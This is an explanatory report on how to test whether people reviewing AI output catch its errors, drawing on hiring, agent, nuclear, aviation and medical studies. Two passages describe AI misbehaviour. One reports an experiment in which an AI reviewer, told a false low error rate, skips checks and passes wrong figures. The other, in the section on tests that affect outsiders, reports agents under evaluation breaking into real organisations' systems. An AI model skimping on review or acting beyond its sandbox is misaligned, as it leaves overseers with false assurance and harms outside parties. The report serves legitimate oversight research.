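Discrimination can be harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers correct an AI's discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

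With the fair AI, participants made decisions that were less biased by gender, although their own biases still had an effect. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

A reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that an AI favours men by a few points overall, and so is an evaluator who marks each decision right or wrong. To find this kind of error, a pilot has to compare approval rates between groups of similar applicants, which takes many more cases than checking whether reviewers catch an obvious mistake.

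### Reviewing the work of agents

A web-browsing agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and its reviewer may have to check those steps as well as the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, a written log of its actions and screenshots.

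In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

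The next study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

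For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log and compared this new display with the standard one. Each participant used both, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1 per cent) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the standard one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, although the interval for this effect includes no change. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

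The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54 per cent, with either display. The new display's two extra correct judgements came from the right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The catch rate is imprecise, with an interval of roughly 33 to 74 per cent even on the generous assumption that one person's judgements are independent. But a pilot that measured only speed and confidence would have made the new display look better, without revealing that just as many errors got through.

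### A false error rate

Reviewers may miss an error because they never looked at the evidence, or because they looked and didn't recognise the problem. A better display might help only with the second failure. Lijo ran an experiment that separates the two, although its reviewers were AI models, not people.

The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine financial figures from company filings. It could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, and the software counted the lookups. Of 40 drafts, 12 (30 per cent) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and let through 9 of the 12 wrong figures.

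The reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. Errors got through only when it had not looked, which was a sensible choice given its instructions. Under its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, while the expected loss from not checking, at a 3 per cent error rate, was only 18 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

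Lijo is clear that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but its design could be useful for studying them. An evaluator could give two groups of pharmacists the same drafts, tell each group a different error rate, and record how often they open the patient's notes. If the group told the lower rate opened the notes less often, that would be a reason for caution about releasing a system with claims about its accuracy.

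### Rare errors

Errors were much more common in these experiments than most organisations would accept in use. They affected 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms and half of the answers in the final agent study. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The experiments may therefore overstate the share of errors that people would catch in use.

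Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects, much as an airport screener searches a bag. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one display in 10 did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. They also gave up the search sooner when tools were rare.

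In the earlier hospital example, a pharmacist who missed 7 per cent of the errors in AI-drafted medication orders would let through 0.7 harms per 10,000 orders, and one who missed 30 per cent would let through 3. If pharmacists reading orders behave like volunteers looking for tools, a hospital that measured the catch rate on a test set where half the drafts were wrong could therefore underestimate the harm about fourfold. The effect may well be larger or smaller for pharmacists.

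There are also economic reasons to expect less checking when errors are rare. In a model that Lijo sets out, the reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the cost of letting an error through. Write *q* for the share of drafts that are wrong, *κ* for the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* for the time to repair it, and *c* for the time it costs if it escapes. A reviewer who minimises the expected total checks each draft for

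*κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

and does not check at all when *q* is below *q*†. With Lijo's example values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes for *κ*, *R* and *c*, the threshold *q*† is about 0.85 per cent. The reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on a draft if 30 per cent of drafts are wrong, about 4 minutes if 2 per cent are, and none if 0.5 per cent are. A laboratory that uses the first of these error rates is studying someone with good reason to check thoroughly.

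The business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, in work summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that as AI errors become rarer, organisations have to pay more to keep people checking consistently. There is some experimental evidence that better AI makes people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications with AI of varying quality or none. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI.

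Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through if there are fewer errors to catch. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 1.6 tools per 100 displays when 10 per cent of displays contained one, and 0.3 when 1 per cent did. The share missed nearly doubled, but there were a tenth as many tools to find. Similarly, an improved AI can reduce harm even if its reviewers pay less attention.

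### Stakes, session length and observation

People may take less care in a laboratory study than in their jobs because less is at stake. A physician who misdiagnoses a fictitious patient harms nobody, and Merali's participants could earn at most an extra $15 per task for good work. But participants may take more care when they know that researchers are testing their ability to find errors. In the final agent study, many participants used the browser to carry out the agent's task themselves, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little depended on the answer. Because these influences work in opposite directions, the catch rate in a laboratory could be higher or lower than the rate at work.

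Short sessions also have mixed effects. The agent studies lasted an hour each, which is too short to reveal approval fatigue, let alone any loss of skill over months of use, and too short for reviewers to learn where a system tends to fail. Participants in the first agent study expected to learn this with time and focus their checking there.

Comparisons between two displays or two kinds of advice should carry over to real work better than the catch rates themselves, because low stakes and awareness of the test affect both groups. Even so, the display that works better in the laboratory may not work better in real use. A checklist that directs reviewers' attention to problems when half of the answers are wrong might lead them to skip the log when nearly every item has a green tick. An evaluator can test for this by repeating the comparison at a lower error rate, closer to that in real use,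 but collecting the same number of errors takes ten times as many reviews at 5 per cent as at 50 per cent.

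## Full-scale simulation and planted errors

Nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft all rely on people to handle failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Developers in these fields therefore simulate the failures before the equipment enters service and watch what people do. Airports add artificial threats to the X-ray images of real bags to measure how well screeners perform in their ordinary work. Both methods could test a person who checks an AI, and both have known weaknesses.

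### Testing a control room with its crew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the developer of a new control room to carry out an "integrated system validation", in which crews run a simulated plant from a full copy of the control room while the test team makes equipment fail. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues worked out the reasoning behind the test in *Integrated System Validation* (1997). The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) lists what NRC staff look for.

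O'Hara and colleagues argue that checking each part separately is not enough, because the performance of a complex system depends on how its parts work together. They cite the testimony of an operator at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979. He took a high reading on a water gauge to mean that the system held too much water, when the reactor was losing coolant. The emergency procedure supported his interpretation, but its writers had different accidents in mind.

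The developer first chooses scenarios that cover normal operation, failed instruments and displays, serious accidents, and every human action that the plant's risk analysis treats as important. Some must go beyond the written procedures. In one example from the NRC, a tube in a steam generator bursts while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it are out of order, so the crew has to work out the cause from small changes in pressure and water level. Other scenarios test people under strain, such as a burst of alarms after a long quiet period or repetitive work on a night shift. A few deliberately provoke mistakes to see whether the crew can recover. The developer must not fill the list with textbook accidents or scenarios that are easy to run or sure to end well.

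A hospital could test its pharmacist in the same way. After two quiet hours, forty AI-drafted medication orders would arrive at once. One would contain a wrong dose, and the laboratory result that would expose it would be missing from the usual screen.

The participants must be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The NRC also excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for their good performance. Participants receive much the same training as plant staff until their performance stops improving, but they do not rehearse the test scenarios. The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes a 2019 validation that outside consultants planned and carried out.

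Before the test, the developer states how the team will measure performance in each scenario and what result is acceptable. The standard can come from an engineering requirement, an existing system, many earlier systems or expert judgement. The developer also labels each measure as pass/fail or as diagnostic, which means it only helps explain what happened. The NRC rejects submissions that only promise to work out these details later. If a crew fails on a pass/fail measure, the developer has to resolve the problem before the design can be accepted.

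The procedure includes a pilot study, but only to check the test's design, measures and data collection. The pilot's participants may not take part in the validation that follows.

### From a few crews to a conclusion

Simulator time is expensive and licensed crews are scarce, so evaluators have to predict how every future crew will perform from only a few results. O'Hara and colleagues break this inference into four parts. The simulated system has to resemble the real one, the measures have to capture the performance that matters, the test procedure must not distort the results, and the results must be strong enough to support a statistical conclusion.

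In the statistical analysis, they assume that performance is unacceptable until the developer shows otherwise. If they instead assumed that the design was acceptable, a small or careless study would favour approval, because it would be unlikely to find anything wrong. They also look at every run, not only the average, since five crews that do well do not make up for one that loses control of a reactor. Because there are few crews, random assignment could by chance give the hardest scenarios to the weakest ones, so the test team balances the assignments by hand.

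A trial with few crews is most informative when they perform well inside the limit. Suppose six crews each have 10 minutes to isolate a leak, and all succeed. If the developer counts only successes, the result is compatible with anything from 54 to 100 per cent of crews succeeding. But suppose the six took 4.5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes. If crews' times follow a bell curve, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of crews would finish within about 8.5 minutes.

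That argument depends heavily on the assumption that the times follow a bell curve. A crew that misunderstands the leak might take 40 minutes, and six ordinary times are little evidence of how often that happens. The argument is also harder to make for a pharmacist, who either catches a wrong dose or doesn't, so there is no margin to measure.

Simulators also have limits, because crews know that something is about to go wrong and their decisions have no consequences for a real plant. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, an operator did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. It would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and shut the plant for a long clean-up. Crews in a simulator face no such clean-up. The NRC asks developers to record such differences and explain how they affect the conclusion. O'Hara and colleagues add that a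 successful programme has only "failed to invalidate the design", and they treat it as one part of a wider safety evaluation.

The method still leaves much to judgement. Five experts ranked 11 topics by their importance to regulatory review and how urgently each needed guidance, and they put integrated system validation first (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021).

### Fifteen users per group

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a smaller test of the same kind for many medical devices. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, calls this human factors validation. People who represent the intended users work with the final design under realistic conditions and carry out every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or skipped. Observers note errors and near misses, then ask the participants what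 led to them.

The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. It cites Laura Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner repeatedly drew smaller groups from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each group ran into. Groups of five found about 85 per cent on average, but the worst found only 55 per cent. Groups of 15 found 97 per cent on average and never less than 90 per cent.

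Fifteen people are enough to reveal most common problems. If a button confuses one user in five, the chance that it confuses at least one of 15 participants is about 96 per cent. The chance falls to 79 per cent for a problem that affects one user in ten, and to 14 per cent for one that affects one in a hundred.

A test can reveal a problem the first time it occurs, but estimating a catch rate takes many observations. If each of 15 pharmacists reviewed one wrong order and 14 caught it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 68 per cent to nearly 100. The FDA does not use the test to estimate rates. One serious error is a reason to look for its cause and perhaps to change the design, even if the other 14 participants did well. A hospital could use such a test to discover that pharmacists press "approve" when they mean to open the patient's record, but it would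 need a different study to claim that they catch 90 per cent of the AI's errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing tested how pilots responded to the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), but the tests left out much of what pilots later faced in flight. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It needed no approval from the pilots, who were on the loop.

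The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed that risk in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, promptly adjust the trim to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. Partly because of these assumptions, it rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

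To check these assumptions, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faults that could set MCAS off, such as a false reading from the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On the 737 MAX, that false reading could also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

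Pilots faced all of this at once on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The Lion Air crew repeatedly trimmed the nose back up but did not cut the power to the motor that moved the tail surface. The Ethiopian crew cut it but apparently switched it back on later. A day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power and landed safely. The NTSB found that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that safety assessments consider the effect of every alert a fault can cause, and that regulators develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots.

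The simulator test separated the dangerous movement from its cause, and an evaluator can easily do the same with an AI. To test a pharmacist, the evaluator might change one dose in an otherwise normal order. In actual use, the wrong dose might come from a broken connection to the laboratory system, which would also leave other results blank, set off alerts for several patients and keep the telephone ringing. A pharmacist who catches the wrong dose when nothing else is wrong may miss it then, or may notice the broken connection and stop trusting the AI's drafts. The evaluator has to simulate the broken connection to find out how the pharmacist would respond.

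### Planted errors in live work

Airports can measure screeners' performance on the job with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After flagging such a bag, the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial. A screener who lets the bag through sees a message that they missed it. The airport can therefore count how many artificial threats its screeners catch during ordinary shifts, even when no real threats appear.

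A hospital could plant errors among AI-drafted orders in a similar way. The number it needs for a given precision is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *d*²

where *c* is the expected catch rate and *d* is the acceptable margin on either side. To estimate a catch rate of 90 per cent to within 5 points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 140 errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the hospital would need about 7,000 ordinary orders to encounter that many, and someone would have to recheck them all. Planted errors need no rechecking.

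How much time this saves depends on how densely the hospital plants them:

| Share of orders with a planted error | Orders needed for 140 planted errors | Error rate the pharmacist meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,000 | about 3% |
| 2% | 7,000 | about 4% |
| 10% | 1,400 | about 12% |
| 50% | 280 | about 51% |

Planting errors at a low density removes the need for rechecking, but it still takes a long time to collect enough cases. A high density makes the pilot quick, but the pharmacist's work no longer resembles normal service.

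The figure of 140 also assumes that the catches are independent. If 14 pharmacists each review 10 planted errors, and 5 per cent of the variation in catches lies between pharmacists, the hospital needs about 200 planted errors. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) met a related problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. They concluded that an airport needs a large number of results to judge an individual screener fairly, and a large and representative library of threats. The library has to be representative because a gun is harder to see from some angles than others, and harder still behind a laptop.

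Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To find out how often pharmacists wrongly override good drafts, the hospital also needs a set of orders that it knows to be correct.

Planting errors also carries practical risks. Unlike the picture of a gun in threat image projection, a planted dose that the pharmacist misses could reach a patient, so the software has to withdraw the order as soon as the pharmacist decides on it. It also has to tell the pharmacist that the order was planted before they call the doctor about it.

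### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A high catch rate on planted errors may only mean that they were easy to spot. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, some drafts contained a figure from the wrong company, which left the same number in the draft twice. When the reviewer could look up between one and nine lines, it caught 89 per cent of these errors, compared with 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds. Lijo meant to compare planted errors with the drafting AI's own, but the AI made none in 140 briefs.

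The most obvious source of realistic errors is the AI's own past mistakes, which the evaluator can plant again in the proportions in which they occurred. These mistakes should come from an independent check of the AI's output rather than from reviewers' corrections, which include only the errors that reviewers caught. A new version of the AI may make different mistakes, in which case the evaluator would have to collect a new set.

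An audit can show whether the planted errors were too easy to catch. Suppose that over 2,000 orders the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of the planted errors and corrects 36 genuine ones. If genuine errors are equally easy to catch, there were about 40 and the pharmacist missed 4. Software engineers have used this reasoning since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones remained. Now suppose a second pharmacist rechecks the orders and finds 14 missed errors instead of 4. The catch rate for genuine errors is then 36 out of 50, or 72 per cent, with an interval of roughly 58 to 84 per cent. The planted errors were too easy, and the hospital learned this from fewer than a third of the 7,000 orders.

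Planting also makes errors more common than in ordinary work, which may keep pharmacists more alert because of the low-prevalence effect. The hospital can look for this effect by planting errors at different densities. If pharmacists catch 92 per cent of planted errors at a density of 10 per cent and 85 per cent at 2 per cent, they probably catch an even smaller share of errors when none are planted.

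Alternatively, the hospital can keep planting errors after release at the pilot's density, much as airports run threat image projection during normal screening. Any extra alertness the planted errors cause then becomes part of the control, and the pilot measures the arrangement that patients will depend on. But the pharmacist will permanently spend part of their time on orders that no patient needs. If managers later stop planting errors to save that time, the catch rate from the pilot no longer applies.

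## Silent trials and first live use

A silent trial tests the AI on whatever cases arrive, unlike planted errors, which test reviewers on mistakes that an evaluator has chosen. For each case, the software stores the AI's hidden output, its inputs and the time. Weeks or months later, the evaluators compare the output with what was actually wrong with the patient. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital can also use a silent trial to choose the score at which the system should raise an alert, or to check that it works equally well for different groups of patients.

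Developers do most of their early testing on stored records, which are more complete than live ones. Suppose an AI drafts a medication order at 8:00 and the patient's kidney results arrive at 9:30. In a test on last year's records, the file will already include those results, and the AI will appear to take account of information it would not have had. A silent trial exposes this problem if the software saves the record as it stood at 8:00. It can also reveal that the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, or that the inputs reach the AI in a form it can't use.

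### A model that flagged every kidney

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The condition often resolves without treatment, but some children need surgery. Doctors follow these infants with repeated ultrasounds, often for several years, and some of the infants have further tests that involve radioactive tracers, needles and catheters. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to predict from the ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed, meaning that the child eventually had surgery.

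The model had an AUC of 0.90 on scans held back from the original data. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidney scans, on which the AUC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so it caught all 136 obstructed ones but cleared none of the other 387, a failure that an evaluator who counted only missed cases would not have seen.

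The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.84. They had first suspected a change in the patients, because the children in the silent trial were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61 in the original data) and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51 before the format was changed, and to 0.85 afterward.

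The researchers had found this repair by trying several on the same scans, so they needed to confirm the result on other scans. They retrained the model on the old and new scans together, then ran a second silent trial with 711 more. The AUC was 0.91, which is good evidence that the repair worked, although part of the improvement over 0.85 may come from the retraining or from easier cases.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. The researchers had set the model's threshold to catch at least 90 per cent of obstructed kidneys, because they considered missing one especially harmful. In the second trial it caught 97 per cent but cleared only 54 per cent of unobstructed ones. At those rates it would have raised about 73 correct flags and 290 false ones, so only one flag in five would have been correct. The trial couldn't test whether surgeons would keep taking the flags seriously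 after seeing that many false alarms.

The results for particular groups of patients are much less certain than they look. For girls, Kwong and colleagues report that the model caught 100 per cent of obstructed kidneys, with a confidence interval from 100 to 100. But there were only six such scans, and the exact interval for six out of six is 54 to 100 per cent. Many children also had several scans. The 75 scans of obstructed kidneys in the second trial came from 28 patients, so they contain less information than scans of 75 different children would.

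### What silent trials usually measure

The Toronto researchers also met with clinicians and asked families what they thought of the model. Of the 44 families who answered, 68 per cent supported the use of AI in their child's care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) found that such questions are unusual in silent trials. The review included 75 articles out of 891 screened, all from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all of the 75 reported the AUC or similar measures of technical performance. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established about the patients in that setting, and how thoroughly they did so varied widely. The articles contained relatively little about the people who would use the system or how they would interact with it.

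No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others reported the bare minimum. Her co-author Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the hydronephrosis study, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool.

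A large trial in Greater Manchester shows how useful the technical measures can be and what they don't measure. Seven hospital trusts had an AI system that could detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and they had to decide which findings should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the system silently on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. They also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients known to have lung cancer.

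| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Family doctors' X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 91% | 11% |
| 32 | 96% | 22% |
| 41 | 97% | 38% |

The clinicians chose the set of 32. Without a silent trial, they would have had to guess how much urgent work each set would create.

But nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. To avoid that work, Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1 per cent had a cancer visible on the X-ray. They estimate that 99.95 per cent of the X-rays the system left unflagged came from people without cancer, only slightly better than the 99 per cent that a system that flagged nothing would score. The set of known cancers also excluded any that the radiologist's original report had missed, so the study can't show whether the AI would find cancers that radiologists overlook.

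Bramley and colleagues count hiding the output as a safety advantage because it eliminated the risk of automation bias, but it also made automation bias impossible to measure.

### Adding a reviewer to a silent trial

In the formula for wrong decisions after review, a silent trial can estimate *e*, the AI's error rate, but not *c* or *w*, because nobody reviews the output.

A silent trial does show how the AI and the staff perform separately on the same cases, which puts limits on how they could perform together. In the earlier example, an AI diagnosed 90 per cent of cases correctly and doctors diagnosed 80 per cent correctly. Suppose a silent trial of 1,000 such cases found that both were wrong in 20 and at least one was wrong in 280. A doctor who saw the AI's answers would make 20 errors if they always sided with whichever was right, and 280 if they always sided with whichever was wrong.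 The AI alone would make 100. So even a silent trial with perfect measurements would not rule out a doctor removing four-fifths of the AI's errors or nearly tripling them.

A second reviewer could partly solve this problem by judging the hidden outputs. In the hospital with AI-drafted medication orders, the usual pharmacist would handle the real orders without seeing the drafts. A colleague would review the drafts for the same patients on a copy of the system, where pressing "approve" has no effect. Someone else would then determine which drafts were right. If 2,000 drafts contained 40 errors and the second pharmacist corrected 32, the catch rate would be 80 per cent, with an interval of about 64 to 91 per cent. The hospital could also count wrong overrides from the same reviews.

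These errors would be the AI's own and would occur at their real rate, so this design avoids two of the main weaknesses of planted errors. But it would in effect be a laboratory experiment on fresh cases, because the second pharmacist knows that no patient will receive the drug, has no wards waiting, and can't ring the doctor about a strange dose without interfering in the patient's care.

Alternatively, the evaluators could show the output to the treating clinician once the decision is final and ask whether it would have changed their mind. This takes less staff time and involves someone who knows the patient. But a clinician who learns they missed something serious ought to act on it, and the trial then stops being silent for that patient.

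Hiding the output does prevent the AI from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. In Toronto, a kidney counted as obstructed if a surgeon operated. In live use, a high score might persuade a surgeon to operate, and the operation would make the score look correct. Live use can also make a correct warning look wrong. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the example of a sepsis alert that leads to early treatment, after which the patient does well. A model retrained on such records may learn that similar patients are at low risk.

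### Reporting the first live studies

A hospital eventually has to show reviewers the system's real outputs on real cases to learn how they respond. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report about such early, small, live studies of AI that supports clinical decisions. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on its 27 items, 17 of which are specific to AI. Researchers should describe who will use the system, where it fits into care and how they expect it to affect patients. They should also report errors and safety risks, how easy the system was to use, and how often users departed from its recommendations and why.

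Reviewers' reasons for overriding the AI can help evaluators tell justified overrides from wrong ones. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and sets no minimum catch rate or number of reviewers, so a study of three nurses in one clinic could follow every item.

Live evidence of any kind is still limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after its development, found by searching the literature up to February 2026. Some of the 18 were silent or methodological. The live studies came mostly from high-income countries, with an emphasis on radiology.

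### Eye screening in Thailand

Some of the most detailed observations of first live use come from Thai clinics that tested a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for grading, which could take up to 10 weeks. The AI was meant to give a result in under 10 minutes.

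The AI had done well in an accuracy study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), which compared it with the screening programme's own graders on 25,326 images. The AI detected 97 per cent of the cases that needed referral and the graders detected 74 per cent. Both correctly cleared at least 96 per cent of the cases that did not need referral. Specialists had mostly rechecked images on which the AI and the grader disagreed, which inflated both detection rates. Adjusting for this lowered them to 86 per cent for the AI and 61 per cent for the graders.

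The comparison left out 4,595 images, about 15 per cent of the total, because the AI, the grader or both could not grade them. A clinic could not leave out the patients behind such images. The researchers acknowledged that excluding these images may have inflated the AI's performance.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the system and interview them. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Under the original protocol, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work or finding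 transport.

If the system rejects a fifth of images from healthy eyes, and every rejection leads to a referral, it clears only about 77 per cent of healthy eyes instead of 96. The AI would still read the remaining images as accurately as before.

Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only 10 in the first two hours. Nurses also spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. Some believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, but the protocol required a referral, so they could not prevent a journey they thought was unnecessary.

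A silent trial might have revealed the rejected images and the slow uploads, but it would not have shown how nurses dealt with a rejection in front of the patient, or how it affected the patient. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the protocol during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. The fieldwork also found that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

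Interviews and observation cannot establish how often the system was right. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured this in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, where the AI gave its results on the spot. Retinal specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The AI detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 85 per cent, with almost identical rates of false alarms.

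The specialists' 85 per cent was measured on all sight-threatening cases, most of which the AI had also detected. It is therefore not a catch rate, which would cover only the cases the AI missed. Those cases may well have been harder for the specialists too, so the share they caught could be much lower.

Routine screening would also use different reviewers. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the usual graders in Thailand's programme are not retinal specialists, so they might not match the specialists' low rate of false alarms. A study with real patients in real clinics can therefore still test a safeguard that ordinary use won't have. Yuan and Lee add that some of the supposed benefits remained unproven, such as patients being more likely to keep an appointment when they hear about it on the spot.

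### When a test affects outsiders

The Thai patients had agreed to take part, and the study provided medical supervision. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into the computer systems of real organisations, which had not agreed to any test. A silent trial of a diagnostic model is low-risk because the model's output is only logged. Evaluators can test an agent only by letting it act, so they need to confirm beforehand that its actions cannot reach outside systems, even months before release.

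## Randomised field trials with harm as the outcome

The Thai studies measured how well the AI and the specialists detected eye disease. To learn whether fewer patients lost their sight, researchers would have needed two groups of patients who differed only in how their photographs were read. Randomisation creates such groups, but the conclusions researchers can draw depend on what they randomise.

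### What to randomise

Most trials give an AI to one group and withhold it from another. In the hospital with AI-drafted medication orders, some patients would get orders that the AI drafted and a pharmacist approved, and the rest would get orders that doctors wrote. If the first group suffers less harm, the new arrangement as a whole is safer than the old one. But this could happen even if the pharmacist approves everything, because the AI may write better orders than the doctors. To test the pharmacist's review, the hospital has to use the same AI in both groups and vary only the review.

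| What differs between the groups | What the difference in harm measures |
|---|---|
| AI drafts with approval, or doctors' orders as before | The whole arrangement |
| AI drafts with approval, or without it | The approval step |
| Pharmacist chooses a dose before seeing the draft, or after | The influence of the draft on the pharmacist |
| One pharmacist approves the draft, or two | The second reviewer |

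A trial with more than two groups can test parts of an intervention separately. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI searched medical records for signs of dementia. Doctors diagnosed dementia in 10.3 per cent of patients when they had only the AI's results and in 12.4 per cent under usual care, a difference that chance could explain. In a third group, where clinics used both the AI and a patient questionnaire, the figure was 15.4 per cent. If the trial had compared only this combination with usual care, readers would probably have credited the AI with the increase. But the trial had no group with only the questionnaire, so it can't show whether the AI contributed anything.

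### Wards and dates

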